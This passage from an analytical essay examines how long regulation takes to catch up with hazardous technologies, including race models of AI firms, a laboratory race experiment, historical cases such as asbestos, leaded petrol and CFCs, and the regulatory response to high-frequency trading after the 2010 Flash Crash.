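The disaster in this model also ruins the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms considered losses to the rest of society, but they assume firms do not. If banks' credit models mainly harm borrowers, or if delegation slowly destroys loan officers' skills, the banks may face almost no hazard, and competition would then push them to delegate as fast as they can. Voluntary restraint is therefore more plausible against a sudden catastrophe than against gradual lock-in.

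Detection may also be harder for delegation than for AI development. A bank can see that a competitor has bought a lending model, but it can't easily see whether the competitor's loan officers still overrule the model. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag in detection by admitting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, to track internal progress before release. A law could do the same by requiring disclosure. It would be simpler to write than a limit on delegation, and it might help even if the limit came years later.

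### Who stops first

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said it was very hard to get "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from these remarks and studies two firms that are already racing. Each firm decides when to stop for good, and its rival finds out only after a random delay.

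If the delays are long enough on average, racing forever is an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. A firm that stopped would watch its rival pull ahead while the danger continued. If the news travels quickly, both firms stop eventually, but each would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has done so. (In Itkin's model the delay that caused trouble was the regulator's, whereas here it is the competitor's.)

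Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, in a setting where both would stop immediately if each were sure of the other. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms almost never race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, both immediate stopping and endless racing are possible, and faster detection can at first make things worse. A firm then loses little by racing until it sees the other stop, so neither wants to stop first. Still faster detection makes stopping first worthwhile again. A partly effective monitoring scheme could therefore do harm, at least among firms that are unsure of each other. The pauses that AI companies announced in 2026 are weak evidence of such trust, because the companies mostly acted alone after problems with their own systems.

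### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in a race. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, and the analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs as rival technology companies. In every round each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The average race lasted 9.56 rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize worth £2.

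Unsafe choices carried a private risk for the winner, who could suffer a setback that wiped out all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen Unsafe, and half that for one who had done so half the time. The loser faced no such risk.

| Maximum private risk | Share of choices that were Unsafe (from round 2) | Expected earnings if both always choose Unsafe | Expected earnings if both always choose Safe |
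|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | £1.22 | £1.18 |
| 60% | 56% | £0.54 | £1.18 |
| 90% | 56% | £0.14 | £1.18 |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and people in it chose Unsafe more often than people in the other groups.

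A player whose opponent had just chosen Unsafe had about 2.3 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next. This is the strongest result. But in the analysis planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure falls to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han report it as a change in odds and give no overall rate for players who were behind. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result is barely significant, and is no longer significant if the analysis ignores what players did in the first round. After a round in which both had chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead slightly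 more likely to choose Unsafe again.

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, in which simulated players tend to copy strategies that earn more. Two of its four strategies are always Safe and always Unsafe. The other two open with either Safe or Unsafe and then copy the opponent's last move. Always choosing Safe is never an equilibrium, because an opponent can open with Unsafe, copy Safe moves from then on, and win by half a step at almost no risk. This is the same kind of lead as *L*(1 − *g*), with one round's head start at a speed advantage of half a step, and the other player never makes it up.

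The fitted model reproduces the small gap between the two riskier groups and the larger gap between them and the 10% group, but it does so by assuming that players hardly respond to earnings. When simulated players copy success strongly, Unsafe choices almost disappear at 90% risk, whereas real players still chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The model explains how opening aggressively and then copying could persist, but it is not independent evidence that firms behave this way.

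The game tests whether people hold back once they can see everything a rival does. Each player saw the other's choice after every round, so the detection lag was as short as the game allowed, yet most choices were still Unsafe. Short races left little time for retaliation, which may explain part of this, but the result suggests that quick detection is not enough without some way of making promises or a longer future to protect. A game with a £2 prize can't show how often a company would cut corners. Companies have boards, lawyers and reputations, and can negotiate, while these players could not talk to each other. The private setback in the game also differs from a disaster that ruins both firms or harms the public.

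### When the rivals are governments

Competition between states can delay the law itself. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the reasoning behind this the Regulation Sacrifice. Abiri summarises it as "win first, tidy up later", meaning that a government should postpone or weaken its AI rules until its lead over foreign rivals is secure.

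Waiting for a secure lead adds an unusual delay to the response lag, because its length depends on what the rival does. A determined government can speed up drafting and enforcing a law, but if its rival keeps catching up, the wait never ends. Meanwhile, the race speeds up the technology, which may also shorten the response window.

Abiri finds this reasoning in both leading AI powers. In the United States, supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation warned in 2025 that the country would otherwise lose to China, though the ban did not become law. China's 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and strict content controls. The evidence on motive is weaker for China because its government debates such choices in private. The same reasoning also weakens international agreements. According to Abiri, the only binding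 commitment in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at a 2023 AI safety summit, was to meet again.

Deferring rules makes sense only if three assumptions hold. One is that a temporary burst of speed produces a durable lead. Abiri counters that the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one, on a public ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity.

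Another assumption is that rules slow developers enough to matter. Abiri cites a British scheme that let financial firms test products under supervision and cut their authorisation time by 40%. But the article also reports that a Chinese security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. If leads last only months, a delay of that length could erase one. Abiri's evidence that leads are short therefore suggests that badly designed rules could do more harm to a leading developer, although it also suggests that there is less to gain from leading.

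The last assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away. Abiri thinks this is wrong, because adversaries soon gain the same capabilities, and because weak oversight makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over advanced AI more likely.

The best reply is that past convergence may not continue. Data centres costing many billions of dollars, controls on chip exports and the difficulty of switching away from established software could make a lead last longer. Abiri also concedes that even a one-year lead might justify the sacrifice if it were decisive, for instance by letting a country secure its critical infrastructure or make a breakthrough in defence. The convergence figures, which end in February 2025, can't rule that out.

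But the reply supports deferring only rules that significantly slow a competitor down, which a duty to record AI decisions hardly does. It also depends on the winner regulating afterwards, when companies that had grown without rules would have more reason to resist them.

Governments could instead agree to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The detection lag would probably be longer there, because a rival government would have to let evaluators into its laboratories, whereas evaluators entering a company need only that company's consent.

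## How long regulation took for earlier technologies

In 1987 governments agreed to restrain a profitable technology by signing the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. Two chemists had warned thirteen years earlier that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Binding rules on other hazardous technologies took much longer.

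Many of the relevant dates come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories with volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency asked its contributors when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did about it, and what harm or expense their action or inaction caused. Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, add an older case, the windmills that drained farmland around the Dutch town of Delft.

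| Technology | First use | First credible warning | First binding rule | Extent of use at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1879, when mining began in Canada | 1898 | 1931, dust controls in factories | Over 100 products since about 1900, and use still growing |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | 1973, limits on lead content | Over 70% of petrol by 1937; 200,000 tonnes of lead a year from exhausts by 1973 |
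| Lead house paint (US) | Before 1800 | 1892, in Australia | 1971 | On the walls of tens of millions of homes |
| CFCs | About 1930 | 1974 | 1978, US ban on most aerosols; 1987, treaty | Worldwide, about a million tonnes a year by the mid-1980s |
| Drainage windmills (Delfland) | 1400s | Disputes over water levels, undated | 1562, a fixed water level | Common wherever land drained badly |
| Ride-hailing (California) | 2010 | 2010 | 2013 | Several dozen cities |

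Some of these dates depend on what one counts. Histories of CFCs usually give 1987 as the date of the first rule, but the United States had banned most CFC aerosols nine years earlier. The American paint law of 1971 covered only federally funded housing, and a general ban on lead in household paint followed in 1978. *Ethyl lead gas history* dates the end of leaded petrol in the United States to 1986, while the European agency's chapter dates it to 1995. Regulators cut the permitted lead to a trace in 1986, and the complete ban for road vehicles took effect at the start of 1996.

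### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust had injured workers' lungs. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, describe what followed. A London doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who said the nine people he had started work with had all died at around thirty. The doctor added that factories were now trying to keep the dust down. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry left asbestos-related illness off its list of industrial diseases. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but British officials had investigated twice in the previous decade and found too little evidence to act.

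Two government inspectors finally carried out a proper survey of 363 workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, including two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. The survey probably understated the problem because it left out people who had already quit through illness. Once the government had its own figures, it took only a year to issue regulations. But the regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and officials brought just two prosecutions under them between 1931 and 1968. If a response counts only when officials enforce it, the lag was closer to seventy years than to thirty-three.

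Asbestos also causes cancer, which takes even longer to appear. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, develops on average about forty years after exposure. This delay creates what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". By the time researchers can measure the effect of a given level of dust, factories have usually reduced the dust, and employers can say that the findings no longer apply. Nobody can test that claim for another twenty to forty years. AI suppliers could make the same reply about lost skills. By the time a study showed how ten years of using a credit model had affected loan officers' skills, the bank would have replaced the model several times.

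Most experts accepted by 1964 that asbestos caused the cancer mesothelioma, but the Netherlands did not ban it until 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. Greenpeace had an interest in a high estimate, though the 52,600 figure came from a Dutch ministry.

Not everyone accepts that a ban was the right remedy. In *Asbestos*, a chronology in a British medical journal, Murray (1990) argues that asbestos still has useful applications if industry controls it properly. When Canada challenged the French ban, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges considered that argument and ruled in 2001 that nobody had shown that controlled use worked.

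### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s General Motors (GM) needed an additive to stop engines knocking, and its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a lead compound worked. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that in 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, a chemistry professor who knew of military research on the compound warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger over busy streets. Midgley replied that the average street would be free of detectable lead, but admitted that GM had no experimental data.

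At first officials responded quickly. In 1924 about a dozen workers making the lead additive died and many others fell mentally ill, and New York banned the fuel. In May 1925 the US Surgeon General called a conference, which lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, warned the conference that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee investigated. In seven months the committee studied 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers, and it found no good grounds for a ban. It also asked for long-term research, because wider use might produce harms that a short study would miss.

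The Public Health Service never did that research. For the next forty years the industry paid for all the studies. Its chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the additive with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead in the body was normal. His mistake hid the harm, because the comparison group had been contaminated too. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors.

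The removal of lead from petrol began when the car industry needed it. GM had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, and in 1970 it announced that its new cars would have catalytic converters, which lead ruins. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited lead in all petrol in 1973, and the rule survived a court challenge in 1976. Germany had set its own limit in 1972. Britain received similar medical advice in 1971 but moved more slowly, and Needleman and Gee note that Britain had Europe's largest plant making lead additives. Britain later set a blood lead level at which doctors should act, but the vast majority of people were already below it.

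Leaded petrol had over 70% of the American market by 1937, far past the 50% lock-in point used as an illustration in the response-window calculations, but governments still got rid of it. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995. Refiners could raise the quality of petrol in other ways, and drivers barely had to change anything. The lock-in point for petrol therefore depended on whether there was a workable substitute as well as on the level of use. The damage lasted longer than the practice, since lead stays in soil and the harm to a child's brain is mostly permanent.

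### Which delay was longer

Which lag was longer, visibility or response, depends on what counts as usable evidence. The table gives both lags twice for the three best-documented cases, once based on the earliest credible warning and once based on the later finding that settled most of the dispute.

| Case | Usable evidence | Visibility lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, Britain | Deane's report, 1898 | 19 years | 33 years |
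| Asbestos, Britain | Official survey, 1930 | 51 years | 1 year |
| Leaded petrol, US | Professor's warning, 1922 | None | 51 years |
| Leaded petrol, US | Patterson's paper, 1965 | 42 years | 8 years |
| CFCs | Chemists' hypothesis, 1974 | 44 years | 4 years (US aerosols), 13 years (treaty) |
| CFCs | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | 55 years | 2 years (treaty) |

If an early warning is enough for regulators to act, the response lag was longer than the visibility lag for asbestos and leaded petrol, but shorter for CFCs. If regulators need something close to proof, the visibility lag was the longer one for all three.

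The first reading seems fairer for leaded petrol. Officials had a specific warning, a committee that asked for more research, and a poison whose effects doctors had known since Roman times. They lacked a long-term study because they had chosen not to fund one. A visibility lag that lasts because nobody looks for the harm is partly a failure to respond. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* gives a later example. British officials cited a lack of evidence that cows passed the brain disease BSE to their calves, but they did not begin research on the question until three years after they had identified the disease. The research showed that cows did pass it on.

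The history of lead paint supports the same reading. An Australian doctor linked the paint to poisoning in children in 1892, and European countries and Australia restricted it widely between 1909 and the 1930s, mainly to protect painters. The United States had access to the same science but waited until the 1970s to restrict lead paint. Because all these countries had the evidence, it can't explain a gap of forty years or more.

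The two lags cannot be separated for windmills because the date of the first dispute is unknown. Farmers near Delft used so many windmills to pump water off their fields into a shared basin that it threatened to flood the surrounding land. The local water authority had made this worse in 1444 by ordering the mills to run whenever there was enough wind. Jasanoff's objection would lead one to expect this kind of legal contribution to harm. The authority began issuing permits and in 1562 fixed the basin's water level. A late rule could still work because the authority didn't have to remove any windmills.

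### Why CFCs moved faster

Engineers adopted CFCs around 1930 because they were much safer than the refrigerants they replaced, and nobody imagined before 1974 that they could affect the ozone layer. The European agency thinks people might still have been more careful, since chemists knew CFCs were artificial, lasted for many years and would spread everywhere.

Governments responded fairly quickly after Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland proposed in 1974 that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. American officials adopted their first rule four years later, before anyone had detected ozone loss clearly caused by CFCs. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, a case study from the environmental policy institute IGSD, calls this "an Immediate Global Response" in its subtitle. Thirteen years was fast compared with the regulation of asbestos, but it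 was not immediate.

Substitutes help to explain this, but having one was not enough. Aerosol makers could switch to other propellants or to pump sprays at little cost. Safe replacements for refrigerators were not ready in 1987, but the big chemical companies expected to make and sell them, and a treaty would guarantee buyers for a product that cost more than CFCs. The companies that knew of a substitute for leaded petrol had a reason to hide it. Midgley had driven a car to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend of petrol and 30% alcohol and praised its performance. By 1925, with money invested in lead, he and his employer denied that any alternative existed. Some American oil refineries were using mineral wool instead of asbestos by the 1940s, but asbestos cartels worked to slow its spread. A substitute therefore seems to speed up regulation mainly when companies with political influence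 expect to profit from it, and no such company owns human judgement, the alternative to delegation.

CFC production was also concentrated, with the American company DuPont alone making about a quarter of the world's supply. The treaty limited production and trade because officials could then count what left a small number of factories instead of inspecting millions of refrigerators. American producers were already subject to the aerosol ban and expected more national rules, so they wanted a treaty that would bind their foreign rivals too. In Needleman and Gee's account of the British potteries, Josiah Wedgwood, a manufacturer worried by lead poisoning in his works, similarly asked the government to extend factory law to the whole trade so that less careful competitors would face the same costs. Other potters objected, and the law took about thirty years. The Montreal Protocol dealt with holdouts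 by restricting its members' CFC trade with countries that didn't join.

The harm to the ozone layer was also easy to measure once people looked in the right place. British scientists in Antarctica had recorded ozone since the 1950s, and in 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues reported that the spring level had fallen by more than a third. Governments signed the treaty two years later, while researchers were still working out the cause, and tightened it several times as the evidence improved. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credits the discovery to "good fortune rather than good judgement". The measurements had been part of general research, and nobody had set up a system to watch for damage from CFCs. Mégie (2006) writes that stricter rules a few years earlier could have prevented or shortened much of the problem at a fairly modest extra cost.

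Some of these conditions hold for AI development, which a few companies dominate. But delegation happens inside thousands of banks, hospitals and government offices, and there is no measurement of its effects on skill or bargaining power comparable to the ozone reading.

### How long rule-making takes by itself

All of the delays above include years when officials were not trying to write a rule. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a study by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, measures how long rules took once officials at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, started working on them. OSHA issued 58 significant standards between 1981 and 2010, which took 93 months on average, or about seven and three-quarter years. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years.

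Experts and officials blamed OSHA's slow rulemaking on growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and courts that demand strong evidence. OSHA can issue emergency rules that skip most of the process, but by the time of the report it had not done so since 1983 because it found the legal test so hard to meet. A rule about scaffolding took 19 years. Safety+Health's *A delayed process* quotes a GAO official who said that nobody had documented why.

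According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), the auditors found that OSHA's process takes about 50% longer than the EPA's and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department's. That implies averages of about 5.2 years at the EPA and at most 3.9 at Transportation. The next table applies these times to the earlier example, in which harm becomes visible when firms have delegated 10% of decisions, and shows the share they would have delegated by the time the rule came out.

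| Agency speed | Odds double every year | Every two years | Every five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation (3.9 years) | 62% | 30% | 16% |
| EPA (5.2 years) | 80% | 40% | 19% |
| OSHA (7.75 years) | 96% | 62% | 25% |

If lock-in comes at 50%, all three agencies act too late when the odds of delegation double every year and in time when the odds double every five years. The agency's speed changes the outcome only in the middle column, where the EPA and the Transportation Department act in time and OSHA does not.

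The averages probably understate how long regulation took. GAO could time only the standards that OSHA had finished, so the averages leave out rules still in preparation in 2010. One of those rules, on silica dust, had been on OSHA's agenda since 1997 and came out in 2016. The averages also leave out the years before OSHA took up a hazard and the time employers had to comply after a standard was issued.

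These are also rules that an existing agency writes under an existing law. Where no agency has the power to limit delegation, a legislature has to act first. But a government that treats a problem as urgent can move much faster than any of these averages.

### Rules that came before the harm

Biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and some of them worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. In July 1974 a group led by the American biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, and researchers appear to have complied. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on safety precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned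 similar principles into rules for the laboratories it paid for.

The NIH issued its rules on recombinant DNA research less than two years after scientists raised safety concerns in a 1974 letter. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, did not reach patients until 1982. The NIH relaxed the rules from the late 1970s onward as the experiments proved less dangerous than feared. The rules did not bind private companies, though most said they would follow them.

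Blinding laser weapons are the other well-known example. In the 1980s, armies already commonly used lasers to measure distance and mark targets, and several countries were developing lasers designed to damage soldiers' eyes. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the Red Cross then campaigned for a ban. In October 1995, governments adopted a protocol to an existing weapons treaty, prohibiting the use of lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. The protocol took effect in 1998. Armies may still use lasers that only dazzle or that blind someone by accident.

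In both cases, few people had yet built a career or a business on what the rules restricted. A biologist who waited a year lost time but kept the laboratory, and an army that gave up blinding lasers kept all the lasers it relied on. The harm was also easy to imagine before anyone had suffered it, so the prospect of an epidemic from a laboratory or a battalion of blinded soldiers could alarm people without statistics.

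Breaches would also have been easy to notice, so the detection lag was short. Scientists make their reputations by publishing, so a biologist who broke the moratorium would have gained little without admitting it. A blinding weapon leaves a distinctive injury. Complying with the moratorium also meant only a brief sacrifice, and the NIH could punish a breach by withdrawing funding, without new legislation.

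Delegation to AI lacks most of these features, and firms already earn money from it. The closest match is a narrow rule on a use that nobody depends on yet, such as a ban on fully automated decisions in a field where people still make all the decisions.

Neither case proves that the early rule prevented a disaster. The dangerous bacteria may never have been likely to appear, and armies might have found blinding lasers less useful than their designers hoped. When no disaster follows an early rule, supporters can say the rule worked and critics can say it was unnecessary.

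### Ride-hailing

Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010, and within months the city's transport agency and the state regulator ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. It dropped "cab" from its name and continued. In 2013 California created a new legal category for such companies, with requirements for insurance and driver checks. Three years is fast by historical standards, but the rule legalised the service instead of stopping it. Taxi law already existed in 2010, so a lack of law does not explain how Uber kept operating for those three years.

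Fosch-Villaronga, Drukarch and Giraudo write in *A Legal Sustainability Approach to Align the Order of Rules and Actions* that technology companies sometimes stall regulators while they gain market share, hoping to become "too big to be banned". They make the point in passing and do not measure how a company's size changed any official's decision, so what happened in particular places is a better test.

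Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing drivers to pass a fingerprint check. Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to overturn the rule, lost it in May 2016, and left the city within days. A year later the Texas legislature replaced local rules with a state law that did not require fingerprints, and both companies came back. In New York, the mayor proposed a limit on new for-hire vehicles in 2015, when the city had about 63,000. Uber mobilised its customers, and the city dropped the plan. The city council passed a limit in 2018, when the city had more than 100,000 for-hire vehicles. The limit stopped most new licences but let the existing vehicles stay.

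Growth did not always protect Uber. A new Danish taxi law required meters and seat sensors, and the company, which had arrived in 2014, left in 2017. Its Danish operation was small, with about 2,000 drivers by its own count. So the evidence fits a weaker version of "too big to be banned", in which a larger base of customers and drivers makes a ban politically harder, and a company that loses at one level of government can often appeal to a higher one.

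A ride-hailing company has more to lose from a strict rule once it has grown. In 2019 California passed a law that would have made many drivers employees. Uber, Lyft and other companies then spent around $200 million on a ballot measure to exempt their drivers, and voters approved it in 2020. Counting only the years between warning and rule would miss this reversal.

Ride-hailing is also the only technology in the first table that makes decisions. Software, rather than a human dispatcher, chooses which driver gets a job and sets the fare. Even so, cities could have gone back to ordinary taxis with some inconvenience, because taxis were still running and people still knew how to drive. The companies' main protection was political support, which they won in a few years.

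### What the historical record leaves out

Historians write about disasters more often than about hazards that were handled promptly. According to a commentary published by the Cambridge Network, a British business association, the European agency's first volume covered cases where early concerns turned out to justify action. Cases with long delays also produce more victims, court records and archives, so historians are more likely to study them.

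The bias could be large. Suppose that nine hazards out of ten get a rule after five years and the tenth waits fifty, so the average delay is 9.5 years. If historians choose cases in proportion to the length of the delay, the average delay in their books will be about 29 years. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the delays for asbestos and petrol can't be treated as typical. Those delays show how long a response can take when powerful companies resist it. The workplace-safety study is much less affected by this bias because it covered every significant standard that one agency finished.

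A chapter in the agency's second volume examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and accepted only four as genuine false alarms. This suggests that false alarms are rarer than opponents of precaution think, although the classification depends on judgement, and when officials control a hazard early, there is little evidence of how bad it would have been.

Hindsight also affects the starting dates. *Climate change*, by Grassl and Metz, dates the first credible warning about carbon dioxide to 1897. Around that time the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet, and he thought a warmer climate would be mostly welcome. Few readers then could have taken his work as a reason to restrict coal. Deane's warning about asbestos was more direct, but even she wrote that convincing proof required reliable statistics on deaths, which were practically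 impossible to collect in the time her office had. A government that acted on every report as strong as hers would also have acted on some that proved wrong, and the case histories do not count those.

Kolacz and Quintavalla conclude that regulation follows widespread use, not invention, but their choice of question may have settled that answer in advance. They examined only what authorities did after a technology had appeared and begun to have effects, and they deliberately left out laws passed beforehand out of fear. The rules on recombinant DNA, for example, would not have fitted their study.

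The greatest difference from AI is that asbestos, lead and CFCs did not take over anyone's decisions. When governments restricted them, officials, engineers, doctors and companies could still do everything they had done before. Early decision-making software, such as algorithmic trading, is a closer comparison, although there are fewer cases and they are more recent. The physical hazards probably make institutions look slower than they are with ordinary problems, since historians chose the worst cases. They may also make late responses look more effective than they usually are, because a refinery that stopped adding lead in 1980 still had people who knew how to make petrol without it.

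## Earlier cases of handing decisions to algorithms

Share traders, landlords and the Australian welfare agency handed decisions to software years before companies began selling AI agents. In each case, complaints of harm followed and institutions responded, so these cases show how long the response took and whether people regained control of the decisions.

### High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading (HFT), computer programs buy and sell shares by placing very large numbers of orders. They usually hold shares only briefly and are designed to end the day with almost none. People write the programs and can switch them off, but the programs decide what to buy, when and at what price.

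Traders called specialists used to work on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, each responsible for keeping the market in particular shares orderly. Trading there stayed mainly manual until October 2006, when the exchange opened its quotations to full automation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) reports that the average time to execute a small order fell from 10.1 seconds in January 2005 to 0.7 seconds in October 2009. Over the same period, the exchange's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 79% to 25% as automated competitors took the business. By January 2010, estimates typically put high-frequency trading at half or more of all US share trading, and high-frequency firms had largely replaced specialists in many markets.

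A rule change also encouraged automation. An older rule had stopped other markets from trading at a worse price than one quoted by hand on a trading floor, so fast markets sometimes had to wait for a slow one. The SEC removed this protection for manual quotes in 2005 and later called that decision an important impetus for the New York exchange's automation.

At about 2:40 p.m. on 6 May 2010, in what became known as the Flash Crash, futures on the S&P 500 share index fell 5% in five minutes. They recovered over the next ten minutes, but meanwhile the prices of hundreds of shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC, reports more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Shares in the household goods maker Procter &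 Gamble fell 36% and regained most of the loss within minutes.

One large investor had started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts with no limit on price or time. Other firms' systems then hit their risk limits, and traders who didn't trust the prices on their screens cut back or stopped. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010), Berman, who led the SEC's analysis, reports that 17 high-frequency trading (HFT) firms made 40–50% of the day's trades by value, about their usual share. They sold as prices fell, but he found no evidence that they had directly caused the selling. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market, concludes that HFT firms did not cause the crash. In a survey that June, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed overreliance on computers and HFT for the day's volatility.

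The harm was visible within minutes, but finding the cause took months. Each exchange stored its records in its own format, and the SEC needed three months to combine them. Regulators acted before they knew the cause.

| Measure | Date | Time after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| SEC proposes risk checks for brokers who give clients direct market access | January 2010 | Before it |
| Trial of circuit breakers for individual shares | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
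| SEC adopts the market-access rule | November 2010 | 6 months |
| Most of the market-access rule applies | July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price bands ("limit up-limit down") start operating | April 2013 | 2 years 11 months |
| First penalty under the market-access rule | October 2013 | 3 years 5 months |
| EU rules on algorithmic trading apply | January 2018 | 7 years 8 months |
| SEC makes the price bands permanent | April 2019 | 8 years 11 months |
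| Brokers start reporting to a single audit trail | June 2020 | 10 years |

The circuit breakers paused trading in a share that had moved 10% or more in five minutes. Price bands replaced them, and these prevent trades too far from the recent average price. If the price stays stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) cites studies by its own economists and by the exchanges which found that the bands had reduced extreme price swings and cancelled trades. Another study found more pauses and cancellations in smaller shares, but it used data from before the exchanges corrected a fault in how they calculated the bands. On 24 August 2015 the bands caused nearly 1,300 halts, and the exchanges did not fix the reopening procedure until November 2017.

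The market-access rule addressed a danger the SEC had identified before the crash. Some brokers let clients send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without any checks. The SEC (2010) banned this and required brokers to have risk controls. The rule did not prevent the next large accident. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the brokerage Knight Capital made about four million unintended trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate and fined it $12 million.

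These measures came quickly because the regulator already had the power to make them and was reviewing the market. They also cost the industry little, and the exchanges wrote the price-band plan themselves. Proposals to restrict the traders moved much more slowly. In December 2013, SEC commissioner Michael Piwowar complained that the agency had "effectively abandoned" its 2010 review, according to *Equity Market Structure Review Takes Shape* (Flanagan, 2014). In June 2014, the SEC's head announced plans to make unregistered HFT firms register, as the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) reports. The SEC adopted a rule of this kind in February 2024, and a federal court in Texas struck it down nine months later.

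The European Union went further in a single package, MiFID II, which the European Commission proposed in 2011. Firms must test their algorithms, tell regulators they use them and be able to cancel all their orders at once. HFT firms also need a licence. A firm whose programs make a market must agree to keep quoting prices for a set part of the trading day, which partly restores the specialist's old duty. But the duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including extreme volatility, so it may not apply on a day like 6 May 2010.

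None of these rules ended the competition for speed. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) traces it to the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time as they arrive. When futures on the S&P 500 rise in Chicago, a fund in New York that tracks the same index is briefly too cheap, and the first trader to buy it makes the profit. As firms got faster, the typical opportunity shrank from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed.

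The race also hurts firms that offer to buy and sell. Suppose ten equally fast firms watch the same share, and one has posted a price that news has just made wrong. It tries to cancel while the other nine try to trade against it, so its cancellation has a one-in-ten chance of arriving first. The firm covers the expected loss by charging every customer a little more. Each firm spends money to be faster than the rest, but once all have done so, none is ahead. This resembles the bank example, except that these firms have already delegated and now compete over how quickly their machines decide.

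Budish, Cramton and Shim propose that exchanges collect orders and process them together in auctions held, for instance, every tenth of a second. A firm one thousandth of a second faster than its rivals would then have an advantage only 1% of the time, so firms would have to compete on price instead of speed. Few exchanges have tried this. Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long held auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in 2020. Exchanges also earn money by renting space beside their computers to firms that want to be faster.

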